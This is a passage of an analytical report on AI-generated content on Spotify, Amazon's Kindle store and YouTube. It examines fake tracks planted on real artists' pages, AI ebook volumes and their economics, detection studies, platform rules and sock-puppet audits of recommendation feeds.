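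### Plays before and after the exclusion

The Chicago study provides a fairly good baseline from before the badge. Its recommendation network dates from November 2025, and its play counts cover January to May 2026. The baseline is imperfect because Spotify had begun to introduce its spam filter in the autumn of 2025. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, also reports that the company changed its recommender several times in the six months before October 2026.

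Spotify's October statement counts tracks and profiles but does not give the share of recommended plays that went to AI music before or after the changes. The total number of excluded songs does not show how much the exclusions affected what people heard, because excluding 500 popular songs could have a much larger effect than excluding 50 million that nobody was hearing.

Outsiders could answer part of the question by repeating the crawl, if the interface is still open, and checking whether AI tracks still make up 1.2% of the network and appear in 4.4% of simulated sessions. They could also follow badged artists' public monthly listener counts through September 2026. An act that lost most of its listeners within a few weeks of getting the badge had probably depended on recommendations, while one that lost few must have had other sources, such as search, users' own playlists or bots.

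The badge complicates this test because some people will avoid an artist once they know it is not a real person. Public taste may also be changing. Michigan Public cites research by the entertainment data company Luminate that found falling interest in AI music, especially among younger listeners. A comparison with similar AI acts that did not receive a badge would help separate these effects from the recommender's.

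## AI tracks placed on real artists' pages

Spotify's AI Persona badge depends on whether an artist is a real person, so it doesn't cover an AI track that someone files under a real musician's name. In this kind of fraud, often called profile hijacking, the uploader sends a song to a distributor and credits it to the musician, and the streaming services then add it to the musician's page. The uploader doesn't need to break into the musician's account. A member of the band Wild Pink found a party song called "Vibe Check" on his pages that he had not made, and wondered whether to change his Spotify password. The reporter interviewing him for Hearing Things' *Why Is It So Easy to Flood Streaming With AI Slop?* told him it probably wouldn't help.

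The Verge (2024) described an honour system in which streaming services trust distributors to say who made a song, and distributors trust uploaders. Most songs on the wrong artist's page are there by honest mistake, but deliberate fakes get in the same way. Michael West Media's *Shut the door* reported that the fake tracks on the musician Paul Bender's page carried different codes from his own, so any revenue went to the fraudster.

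### What a planted track inherits

A song by an unknown artist starts with no followers and will probably get only a few trial plays. If the same song is placed on an established musician's page, it can reach the audience that musician spent years building. Fans who open the page see it listed as a new release, and the service may announce it to followers or add it to personalised lists of new music. The Verge's reporter found a fake album credited to the band HEALTH in Release Radar, Spotify's personalised playlist of new songs.

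The song may also benefit from the musician's listening history. Before a track has any plays, a recommender can estimate its numbers from other information, such as the artist's name. If it uses the name, a fake credited to a folk singer starts with numbers close to those of the singer's real songs, and the software offers it to people who play them. Spotify tells artists that its approval tool helps ensure that only correct releases count toward their "stats and listener recommendations", which implies that incorrect ones can count too.

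There are no published figures on how many plays of planted tracks come from these lists and how many from fans visiting the page. An older case suggests that the total can be substantial. Input's *Spotify is letting scammers rip artists off in plain sight* described a counterfeit single on the page of the psychedelic rock band Moses Gunn Collective. A music blog chose the single as its track of the day. When Spotify noticed the mistake, it created a separate page, which soon had more than 30,000 monthly listeners. Some of those listeners had probably first heard the song on the real band's page.

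An AI track placed on a real artist's page can make a profit without bots. If the artist has 20,000 monthly listeners and one in ten plays the fake once, it gets 2,000 plays, enough to pass Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum. At €0.004 a play it earns about €8, and it cost perhaps ten cents to make. Michigan Public reported that the aim is to "collect some pennies". This only makes sense in bulk, since an uploader would need about 1,250 such pages to make €10,000.

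The usual targets are lesser-known artists with devoted fans and dormant acts whose return would attract attention, according to Time's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians* (2026). Uploaders have put AI songs on the pages of Uncle Tupelo, a country-rock band that split up in the 1990s, and of the electronic producer Sophie, who died in 2021. The British folk singer Emily Portman had released nothing since 2022 when she found an album called "Orca" on her Spotify and Apple Music pages in July 2025, according to The Sun Daily's *Musicians warn of AI impersonators uploading fake tracks to streaming platforms* (2025). Wilkins reported in *Spotify and YouTube Profiles of Legendary Jazz Musicians Hijacked* (August 2026) that spam farms had filled the profiles of many jazz musicians.

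Musicians can lose plays as well as control of their pages. A member of The Infamists, a Texas band, told the Dallas Observer (*Denton Band Triumphs Over AI Scam*) that a fake album was "stealing streams from our incoming audience" by making people think the band had a new record. If a fan plays the fake instead of a real song, the musician alone bears the loss, which would be at most €8 in the example above.

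The harm to future recommendations could be larger. Michael West Media quotes a warning that listeners' bad reactions to the fakes could count against Bender in Spotify's algorithm. If fans skip a bad song credited to him, a model that learns about artists as well as tracks could lower its estimate of their interest in him and recommend fewer of his real songs to them. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

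### The 404 Media test

On 10 September 2026 a song called "Riding High" appeared on the verified Spotify page of Lathe of Heaven, a punk band from Brooklyn. It also appeared on the band's Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music pages. Maiberg had generated the song from a simple prompt to Udio and released it without the band's knowledge as a test for the news site 404 Media, as he explained in *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music* (2026).

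He did not try to imitate the band. The song sounded nothing like their earlier music, the vocalist was not their singer, Gage Allison, and the cover had a different style. Software that compared the song with the band's earlier releases should have flagged it. Four services accepted the same false credit, so the fault seems to lie in the supply chain they share, not in Spotify alone. Spotify's verification didn't help because it confirms that an artist is real, not that the artist made every song on the page.

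Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d’artistes* (2026) reports that Maiberg said on the social network Bluesky that the test took a few minutes and that the method would work on small bands, dead artists and even Taylor Swift. The few minutes presumably exclude the time the companies took to process the song.

The best available count of AI-generated tracks falsely released under real artists' names comes from Odette Child, a collective that began tracking them in July 2026. By mid-September it had found more than 300, released under the names of stars, other celebrities and dead jazz musicians. That is only a handful a day, but it includes only the fakes that the group noticed. Begeek compares the count with an estimate that 50,000 AI songs reach Spotify daily, but most of those presumably carry invented names.

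Spotify responded that it was investing heavily in detection and working with distributors to stop false deliveries at the source. It acknowledged that profiles nobody actively manages are especially vulnerable. Amazon said it was improving its detection and work with partners and rights holders. Allison found the episode deeply discouraging and said that making and releasing music by hand was one of the last real reasons to carry on.

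Maiberg concluded that neither the streaming services nor the distributors were taking responsibility. Their earlier statements partly support him. In July 2025, an AI song appeared on the page of Blaze Foley, a country singer who died in 1989. Spotify traced it to SoundOn, a distributor owned by TikTok. Spotify also said that it takes action against distributors that fail to police such fraud, according to TechRadar's *Spotify had to pull an AI-generated song*. After the Portman case, Spotify and Apple Music again said that they were working with distributors, SpaceDaily reported. It makes sense for distributors to do the checking because they deal directly with the uploader, but the test succeeded more than a year after the Foley case.

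Services can still withhold royalties if they catch a fake soon enough. After King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard took its music off Spotify, impostors uploaded songs there under the band's name. According to Carroll's *Scammers Share Fake King Gizzard Songs on Spotify*, Spotify said it had removed the songs and paid no royalties on them.

### The band whose recordings appeared under another name

Owen Lyman-Schmidt plays in Makeshift Hammer, a Philadelphia folk duo whose real music appeared under a fake artist's name, the reverse of the usual hijacking. In *AI Bots Stole My Music*, an article for Philadelphia Magazine, Lyman-Schmidt (2026) writes that about two years earlier a longtime listener sent the band a link to an album called "Blue Road" by Carey Dupont. The listener thought somebody had stolen the duo's songs and distorted them.

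The album contained the duo's own recordings, slightly slowed down or sped up. The titles were barely changed, with "Banker and a Liar" becoming "Bankers and Liars" and "Blue Way" becoming "Blue Road". Dupont was on every streaming service but had no other releases, website or concert history. The cover showed a trolley or bus crossing train tracks under an overpass in a way that made no sense, which suggests the image was AI-generated. But changing a recording's speed doesn't require generative AI, so the music itself was closer to ordinary piracy, like the Danish fraudster's altered tracks.

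Royalties for "Blue Road" would have gone to whoever uploaded it. According to the headline of RightsTech's *Band Wakes Up to Find AI Has Stolen 94%* (2026), the band lost 94% of its Spotify royalties, but the article does not explain the calculation. If the copies earned 94% of the combined Spotify royalties for copies and originals, they had nearly 16 times as many plays as the originals. An artist with no presence outside the streaming services is unlikely to have attracted that many people, and the article's subtitle mentions "bot listeners".

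If bots did supply most of the plays, "stolen" could be misleading. The bots would not otherwise have played Makeshift Hammer, so the band did not lose those plays, and the money came from everyone who shares the royalty pool. The duo still has a strong claim to whatever its own recordings earned, and it lost income directly whenever a real person played the copies instead of the originals.

Artdaily's *A pirate stole the band's music*, which covers an earlier theft of the same kind, offers an explanation for why a fraudster with bots might steal songs instead of generating them for a few cents each. Streaming services had made it harder to earn money from noise recordings, which made human-made songs more valuable to fraudsters. AI detectors probably add to that value, because a stolen human recording should pass them.

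The same article describes bots that play tracks through hacked accounts without the owners noticing. Andrew Batey, of the fraud-detection company Beatdapp, said this explains some of the strange recommendations people receive. Unlike the accounts Michael Smith set up for his bots, a hacked account belongs to a real listener, so the recommender learns from plays that person never chose and may then suggest similar songs. Batey also mentioned an account with 694,000 plays in a week, or one every 0.87 seconds, which would be possible only if it played many tracks at once.

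Getting stolen recordings removed can be slow. The victims in Artdaily's article were a duo of lawyers. Amazon removed the copies in about a week, while other services sent form replies. One of the duo wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that a CD manufacturer at first thought they were the pirates. They had to prove that they had uploaded their files to SoundCloud before the copies appeared. They couldn't search the services for the copies until they knew the false names and titles. When they complained to Apple Music, it referred them to the distributor, Warner Music Group. Lyman-Schmidt might never have found Carey Dupont if a fan had not recognised the songs.

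### Why an AI detector is not enough

Hijacking depends on whether the musician agreed to release a song, and a detector can establish only whether software generated it. Lathe of Heaven could legitimately release its own Udio song, and a detector would give it the same result as "Riding High". A detector would also miss fakes made by humans. Input's report on Moses Gunn Collective and another band, TV Girl, attributes the counterfeits to scammers and doesn't mention AI. A music executive told Michigan Public that the problem was "by no means" new.

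Deezer's policy is to remove tracks it flags as AI-generated from recommendations. If detected, a song planted on a real artist's page would therefore stay out of personalised lists, but fans would still find it on the page. If Deezer also labelled the album as AI-generated, some fans would conclude that the musician had used AI.

A detector's result is more useful when combined with other evidence. A song that is flagged as AI, comes from an unfamiliar distributor and is credited to a singer who died in 1989 deserves human review, even if no single fact proves fraud. Used alone, detectors can harm the musicians they are meant to protect. Gouveia (2026), in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, complains that the music industry's crackdown on AI songs, including at the distributor DistroKid, is deleting real artists' work because "the software can't tell who's human". That claim is too broad, but even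 an accurate detector flags some human music.

### Asking the artist first

A more direct remedy is to ask artists before a release appears on their pages. Spotify launched a test version of such a tool, Artist Profile Protection, on 24 March 2026. At that point, a release stayed off the page unless the artist approved it. Gadget Hacks' *Spotify's Artist Release Approval Feature Explained* praised this default as working in artists' favour, and what appears to be an earlier version of Spotify's guidance also describes it.

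Spotify has since reversed the default for most users of the tool. Artists now get a notice when a release arrives in their name, and they can remove themselves from it before it comes out or up to 28 days afterwards. If they do nothing, the release goes live on their page. Only an advanced setting still requires their approval first, and Spotify is testing it with a few artists who often receive false releases. The table compares the two settings.

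| Situation | Standard setting | Advanced setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fake release, artist responds to the notice | Artist can remove it | Artist declines it, and it never reaches the page |
| Fake release, artist misses the notice | Goes live on the page | Stays off the page |
| Real release, artist misses the notice | Goes live on time | May be late and is not credited to the artist |
| Nobody manages the page | No protection, since nobody turned the tool on | No protection, for the same reason |

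The third row probably explains the change. A musician who misses one message could lose the first days of a real release, when fans are most likely to look for it. But the new default gives the least protection to musicians who rarely check their accounts, and neither setting protects dead or inactive artists unless an estate or label takes over the page.

Approval can also cause problems for musicians who share a name. Suppose two singers are both called Anna Lind, and the first uses the advanced setting. The second Anna's distributor sends her new single to the first Anna's page by mistake. Without approval, the single would appear there and one of them would ask Spotify to move it. With approval, the first Anna rightly declines it, and the second may spend her release day without a proper credit while her distributor corrects the error. The second Anna cannot approve the release herself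 because the page is not hers.

Collaborations also take extra work because, according to DistroKid, every featured artist who uses the tool must approve a release or supply a private code that approves it in advance. Anyone who obtains a code can get past the check until Spotify replaces it. The tool applies only to new deliveries, and some distributors' releases are exempt during the test. It covers only Spotify, but "Riding High" also appeared on three other services.

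None of this would have helped Makeshift Hammer, because the uploader of "Blue Road" never used the duo's name and Spotify had no reason to ask them. To catch that kind of theft, a service has to compare new audio with recordings it already holds, and the speed changes may have been an attempt to prevent a match.

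## AI-generated books on Amazon's Kindle store

Musicians usually need a distributor to reach a streaming service, but writers can sell ebooks on Amazon directly through its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP). KDP has no editor selecting manuscripts, and listing a book costs almost nothing. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), an economic study of ebook releases since large language models appeared, puts Amazon's share of global ebook sales at over two-thirds.

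### How readers find a book

A self-published book can reach a shopper through search results, bestseller lists, suggestions on other books' pages or advertisements. Amazon's search software orders the books that match a query. Bestseller lists follow sales rank, which gives recent sales extra weight, so a short burst of sales can put a new book on the list for a narrow category. Suggestions draw on what the same customers bought. Authors can also pay for sponsored places, and since August 2026 they have been able to advertise audiobooks this way too, according to Robinson (2026), in *Is Kindle+ Paying You Less for Page Reads?*

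These routes affect each other. An uploader can use advertisements to get a book's first sales, which raise its rank, and the better rank then brings in buyers who never saw an advertisement.

Coral Hart, a romance novelist who writes with AI, thinks publishing speed matters most. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes her telling the Guardian that Kindle's algorithm favours authors who publish at least monthly. Amazon does not publish its ranking formula, so this is her guess from her own sales. A simpler explanation is that readers who finish one book look for the next, and authors who publish monthly always have another one available. Hart also said she knew of authors who hired more than a dozen ghostwriters, so publishing quickly must have been profitable before AI lowered the cost.

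### How the page pool pays

An ebook that sells for $4.99 at Amazon's 70% royalty rate earns its author $3.49. Books in the Kindle+ subscription earn money by the page instead, from a monthly fund. The rate changes every month, so a worked example needs a fund and a rate from the same month. Written Word Media, a book-marketing company, lists both for June 2025, when the fund was $58.1 million and the rate was $0.004303:

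$58,100,000 ÷ $0.004303 = about 13.5 billion pages

A 300-page novel earned $1.29 each time a subscriber read it to the end, and one sale at $4.99 earned as much as 2.7 complete reads. An uploader with 100 such novels, each read to the end 20 times that month, would have earned about $2,580 from 600,000 pages. Those pages would have been 0.004% of all pages read that month, and an author who earned $1,000 from the fund would have lost about four cents to the uploader. If all AI books together had made up 10% of the pages, the same author would have lost about $100.

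These loss estimates assume a fixed fund, as the dilution formula does for music. But Amazon reviews the size of the fund each month "to make it compelling for authors", so it can offset dilution by adding money. Amazon reports a fund of $67.0 million for June 2026, 15% more than a year earlier. At the June 2025 rate per page, that would have paid for about 15.6 billion pages, so the rate fell if subscribers read more than that.

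Rereading earns nothing, so anyone running bots benefits from a large catalogue. If a subscription costs $12 a month, a fake reader has to get through about 2,800 new pages, or nine or ten 300-page novels, to cover it. The fraudster therefore needs a steady supply of books, much as Michael Smith needed songs, and a language model can provide it.

Since 22 October 2026 the fund has also paid for audiobooks in the United States. Caron (2026), in *Kindle+ for Authors*, explains that authors earn money for each page listened to. If a subscriber reads pages 1 to 50 and listens to pages 51 to 100, Amazon pays for all 100, but listening to the first 50 again adds nothing. Robinson reports that audiobooks narrated by Virtual Voice, Amazon's synthetic narrator, joined automatically if the ebook was already in the subscription. Amazon itself has thus added synthetic audio to the pool, including for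 books that people wrote. Robinson suspects that this lowers what authors earn from reading, but October's fund covers only ten days of the new arrangement, which is too short a period to tell whether it does.

### How many of the new books are AI-generated

Reimers and Waldfogel counted about 10 million new English-language ebooks by querying Amazon's advanced search for each of its 30 categories and each month from 2020 to 2025. Releases stayed at roughly 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025.

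Growth varied a lot by category. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022. The multiple was 6.9 for sports and outdoors, 5.3 for self-help, 4.5 for computers and technology, 3.1 for romance and 1.3 for literature and fiction. Education and teaching shrank slightly.

The economists ran the free previews of 48,193 random titles, about the first 1,000 words of each, through a detector from Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI detection. They counted a book as containing AI text unless the detector classified its preview as fully human. The AI share was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025.

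Almost nobody could have written a book with ChatGPT before its release in November 2022, so nearly any book from 2020 to 2022 that the detector flagged would be a false positive. It flagged hardly any of the 9,923 such books in the sample. The economists also calculated what the AI share would be if AI accounted for all growth since 2022, and the result was close to the detected share. The match is weaker for individual categories. Business books had one of the highest AI shares but grew only 1.6 times, which suggests that some AI books there replaced human-written ones.

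Classifying a book by its preview can miss AI use that is limited to later chapters, or label the book AI-generated when the writer used AI only to polish the opening.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, avoided this problem by running whole books through a newer version of the same detector. They examined 14,419 genre novels, almost all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched them to daily sales data from a large publisher. The detector splits each chapter into passages. They classed a book as "substantial" if the detector labelled more than 25% of its passages as something other than human-written, and as "light" if it labelled a smaller share but at least one.

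| Group | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

In a test on 566,745 texts, the detector's reported error rates were 0.04% for false positives and 0.14% for misses. Even this low false positive rate matters because one wrongly flagged passage is enough to move a book out of the top row. A human-written novel of 200 passages, each with a 0.04% chance of a wrong flag, has about an 8% chance of landing in the light group. It has practically no chance of reaching the substantial group through scattered errors, so the figure for the substantial group is much more reliable.

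The substantial group may include books that a person drafted and a model rewrote, since the researchers counted every passage not labeled "Human Written". Amazon does not ask authors to declare AI help with editing, so a high score does not prove that an author broke its rules.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found AI text in 37% of the books they studied, well below the economists' figure for 2025. They included only fiction, where AI is less common than in travel or business. They also left out every title whose sales rank never got better than 1.5 million, meaning books that hardly anyone bought. Because both teams used Pangram's software, any bias in it would affect both results.

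### Whether anyone reads them

Sales figures are not public, so Reimers and Waldfogel measured readership by the number of customer ratings, after checking that it tracks sales closely. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they recorded ratings in February and April 2026, worked out how fast books of each age gained them, and projected every book's count to six years after release. AI books got about 61% fewer ratings than human books in the same category and month. Their average star rating was also lower, at 4.22 against 4.46.

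Much of this gap comes from who uses AI. In eight smaller categories where the economists collected every release since 2008, more than 40% of recent books by newcomers contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published before 2023. Authors with fewer readers before 2023 were also more likely to adopt it. Comparing books by the same author removes these differences and leaves just over a third of the gap. The gap has also narrowed in these categories, where AI books got about 89% fewer ratings than human ones in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025.

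Some AI books sell very well. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, the share of sales that went to books with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The best-selling of these books sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut. Eight such titles under one author name earned $1.7 million in a year. Hart reportedly published more than 200 novels in one year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of about 250 a book.

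These are the strongest signs that AI text can succeed with paying readers, but neither study tracked how buyers found the books. A bestseller position could come from a recommender, advertising, a pen name with loyal readers or all three.

### Whether readers gain and authors lose

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much AI books changed consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay. They compared all the books released in a year with only the human-written ones, using a model in which each book's appeal depends on its readership. They estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% depending on how readily readers switch between books.

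The gain comes mostly from books of middling popularity. The 200 most popular books a month in each category did not improve. When releases triple, the 500th most popular new book in a category can be better than the 500th was before, even if the average book is worse.

In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel put the long-run gain at 25% to 50%, based on drawing every book from the new distribution of quality. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), NBER's summary of an interim version, gave 5% to 10%. In the abstract of the retitled paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) call the gain modest and give no number.

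The model also cannot produce a loss. In this kind of calculation, adding a book either raises the total or leaves it almost unchanged, because readers are assumed to lose nothing by ignoring a bad one. The calculation leaves out the time readers spend sorting through poor books and the disappointment of those who thought a person had written the book. The size of the gain is therefore informative, but the fact that it is positive follows from the model's assumptions.

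The two studies differ on authors' incomes. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books dilute the market, reporting that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew ninefold. Most of that growth comes from the design of the sample, which contains no books from before 2023 and so starts almost empty. Even with a constant flow of releases, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold by the thirteenth quarter. It grew 38-fold, about three times that, which agrees with the tripling that Reimers and Waldfogel found.

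A fairer comparison uses each book's revenue from pre-orders and about its first 90 days on sale. Among books that sold and had no AI text, revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where it rose by 35%. AI text arrived latest in that genre and was least common there. Human-written books also had a smaller lead over AI books in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited. This is consistent with a shared pool, but also with readers being more willing to try an unknown author when the book costs them nothing extra.

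The researchers say that human-written books themselves earned less, so low-earning AI books cannot explain the fall. But the group of human authors changed between 2023 and 2025. If more beginners published without AI, average revenue would drop even if established authors kept all their readers. Following individual authors over time would settle this. Reimers and Waldfogel did follow groups of authors who had started before 2023 and found that they released more books from 2024 onwards, but these authors could still have earned less per book.

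AI books come at the expense of human authors' pay, according to the headline of Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article, *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*. The evidence is a correlation across genres, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge. They also present their results as relevant to copyright lawsuits against AI companies, and the publisher that supplied their sales data has an interest in those cases.

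### Imitations, false names and unsafe guides

Some AI books harm people more directly than by taking market share. Sumability's *Amazon Limits Authors to 3 Books Per Day to Curb AI Content* mentions suspected AI books that uploaders falsely listed under the name of Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business. Using a living author's name this way resembles putting a fake song on a musician's page, except that the buyer may pay the full price of a book.

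AI-generated summaries and rewrites of real books exploit the book's title rather than the author's name. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) cites two reports about Amazon, one in Wired on "scammy" AI rewrites and one in Rolling Stone on AI knockoffs. A language model can produce a summary within hours of a book's release, when searches for the title are probably highest. The paper also cites a report of a fantasy novel that went on sale still containing an AI prompt for a passage in another writer's style.

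Unsafe guides are the most serious case. In 2023 the New York Mycological Society warned about mushroom-foraging books that appeared to be AI-generated, because a wrong description of an edible species could lead a reader to eat a poisonous mushroom.

Amazon does not publish how buyers reached such books, so the routes in this table are inferences from how each kind works.

| Kind of book | Likely route to the reader | Who loses |
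|---|---|---|
| Fake under a living author's name | Search for the author | The author, and readers who wanted the real thing |
| Summary or rewrite of a new release | Search for the title, or an advertisement beside the original | The author, if buyers mistake it for the original |
| Unsafe guide | Search by subject | The reader |
| Genre novel that readers assume a person wrote | Bestseller lists, suggestions and subscription browsing | Other authors in the genre |

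Recommendation software matters most in the last row. In the first two rows, the reader has already chosen an author or a title, and the uploader exploits their search for it. The foraging guide is in between, because someone who types "mushroom foraging for beginners" relies on Amazon's ranking to find a safe book.

### Amazon's rules

In September 2023, Amazon began requiring authors to declare AI-generated content to the company. It does not show shoppers these declarations, and none of the 14,419 novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample had any disclosure of whether it contained AI text.

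Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared 94 archived copies of the guidelines with the current page and found the same wording throughout, although some coverage in 2026 claimed that Amazon had tightened the rule. Entangled Text sells AI writing tools, but anyone can repeat the comparison. Amazon could still have begun enforcing the rule more strictly.

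Traditional publishers have been less tolerant of authors who conceal AI use. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an outside analysis found it largely AI-generated. The German publisher Rowohlt dropped its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien over undisclosed AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). The same article reports that Hart, who had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises authors not to disclose their use of AI.

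Amazon has changed its limits on uploads much more than its disclosure rule. In September 2023 it capped new titles at three a day, while telling authors that it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers", as Publishers Weekly reported. In 2025 it introduced a limit of ten a week. Since 21 September 2026 it has allowed two new titles a week in each format, such as ebook or paperback (Holloway, 2026, *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*). These changes have cut the maximum number of ebooks an account can publish in a year from about 1,100 to 520 and then to 104.

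The new limit would have roughly halved Hart's output in the year she published 200 novels. It hardly affects the producers Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as the most prolific, who published dozens of books a year. It also doesn't cap the total number of books published. In late 2025, Amazon was adding 300,000 ebooks a month, or about 69,000 a week, and 35,000 accounts releasing two a week could supply all of them.

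Rakuten Kobo, a rival ebook seller, rejects some books before they go on sale. Holloway reports that its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, said it had turned down 45% of the titles people tried to upload. Unlike a weekly limit, this can stop a first upload, but it also gives the company far more chances to reject a human writer by mistake.

Amazon does close authors' accounts. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes authors who lost all their books on sale, had their royalties withheld, and received explanations too vague to act on. It relies on authors who say they did nothing wrong, so it can't establish how often Amazon is mistaken. Closing an account is a heavier penalty than Deezer's removal of a flagged track from recommendations, because it affects an author's whole catalogue.

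Amazon keeps about $1.50 when an AI-generated book sells for $4.99 at the 70% royalty rate. It also collects subscription fees regardless of what people read, and sells advertising to the uploaders. If an uploader pays 50 cents a click and one click in ten leads to a sale, the advertising costs $5 for each copy sold. The royalty is $3.49, so the uploader loses $1.51 per copy while Amazon takes in about $6.50.

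## YouTube: AI videos shown to new viewers

Sales and streaming figures rarely separate what a recommender promoted from what people went looking for. The first videos shown to a new account on a video site come closer. The account has no history, follows or searches, so the recommender alone picks them. In late 2025 the video software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account, and 104 of the first 500 Shorts in its feed were AI-generated.

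### How a sock-puppet audit works

Kapwing's test was a simple sock-puppet audit, which means opening fresh accounts and recording what a recommender shows them. Academic audits usually use software instead of a person. For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, researchers programmed web browsers to open the homepage, search, and watch videos. They ran the browsers on computers in the country, set Kyrgyz as the preferred language, and used each browser only once so that its history could not affect the next run. The software recorded recommendations from the homepage, search results, autoplay and the sidebar, which can differ.

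Other audits follow an account for longer. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), each bot watched about 500 videos a day for about a week, in sessions of roughly 100 so that TikTok would be less likely to detect it. Because testers control everything an account does, they can compare two accounts that differ in one habit to see how that habit affects recommendations.

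The method has several weaknesses. Feeds differ between countries and from day to day, and a test with one account can't measure how much. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such results were hard to reproduce and soon out of date. An audit also records what a platform offers, not what people watch, and most people have years of viewing history that a new account lacks. Testers also have to judge which videos AI made, and they can make mistakes. If a tester misses a quarter of the AI videos and wrongly flags 2% of the others, a measured share of 21% corresponds to a true share of about 26%.

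### The Kapwing study

Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* has two parts, a survey of channels and the test with the new account. Kapwing sells video-editing software, including, according to The Decoder, AI-powered tools, so it benefits from publicity about AI video whatever the results.

For the survey, Kapwing looked through the top 100 trending channels in each country in October 2025. According to the Daily Dot, 278 of the 15,000 channels (1.9%) were entirely "AI slop", Kapwing's term for careless, low-quality AI content. These channels together had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers. The share varied widely by country, with 20 such channels in Pakistan's top 100 and eight in Spain's.

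Kapwing also cites a Guardian analysis of YouTube's figures for July 2025, which found that nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing channels worldwide showed only AI-generated content. This does not necessarily contradict the 1.9% figure, because a list of the fastest-growing channels favours new ones, and few AI channels are old.

Kapwing estimated that the 278 channels earned $117 million a year, or about $1.86 per thousand views. This is far too high if most of the views were of Shorts. In *From the CEO*, his letter for 2026, YouTube's chief executive Neal Mohan wrote that Shorts get 200 billion views a day. At $1.86 per thousand, creators would earn about $136 billion a year from Shorts, but Mohan wrote that YouTube paid out just over $100 billion in four years for everything, including long videos and music. Even if all of that money had gone to Shorts, the average would have been about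 34 cents per thousand views, and the 278 channels would have earned about $22 million a year. The real figure could be much lower. Kapwing took its estimates from the statistics site Social Blade, which applies an average rate to view counts without accounting for whether a channel receives advertising money at all.

In the second part of the study, 104 of the 500 Shorts (21%) were AI-generated, and 165 (33%) were what Kapwing calls "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical videos that are often but not always made with AI. The first 16 videos were neither. If AI videos had made up 21% of the feed throughout, a run of 16 without one would happen only about once in 40 attempts, so the mix probably changed as the test went on. The account had a viewing history after the first video, so later videos may partly reflect how long the tester stayed on earlier ones. Kapwing's description of its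 method does not cover this.

If the 500 videos were independent draws, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. Videos in one feed are not independent, though, and a second account might have been shown a very different mix. Kapwing nevertheless writes in its introduction that 21% to 33% of "YouTube's feed" may consist of AI slop or brainrot, and Net Influencer repeated this without the "may". For AI videos, this is hard to believe given the view counts. If AI-generated Shorts got 21% of 200 billion daily views, they would get 42 billion a day and match the all-time total of the 278 leading AI channels in a day and a half. Smaller channels could account for some of the difference, but it seems more likely that established users see fewer AI videos than the new account did.

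The test also can't show whether YouTube's recommender favours AI videos, because nobody outside the company knows what share of eligible Shorts are AI-generated. A feed with 21% AI-generated Shorts would show them at about four times their share if they made up 5% of eligible Shorts, but at about half their share if they made up 40%. Kapwing acknowledges that only Google, which owns YouTube, could settle this.

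Estimates of the supply of AI videos are too rough to show what share of YouTube uploads they make up. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up the counts that six AI video providers publish and gets about 6.2 billion videos a year, 3.8 billion of them from one tool, Grok Imagine. YouTube receives more than 20 million uploads a day, or at least 7.3 billion a year, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). The totals are similar, but many generated clips presumably never leave the app that made them, and an uploader may join dozens of them into one video.

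### What happens after a nursery rhyme

The New York Times tested what YouTube recommends to small children, and The Star reprinted its report as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026). Over several weeks, reporters watched videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms Rachel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos, looking for visual errors and YouTube's own labels, and running an AI detector.

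In one 15-minute session after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. This is the only percentage in the Times report. If the reporters saw 50 videos, chance alone could move the result by about 14 points either way, and the session may have been one of those with the most AI videos. The Times also counted any video with AI visuals, a broader category than Kapwing's, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

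The test is more informative about how the recommender works. Right after the account watched a studio-made cartoon, YouTube showed it a stream of AI-generated animal videos and alphabet songs. A system that matches videos by audience would be expected to do this, since the same toddlers watch both.

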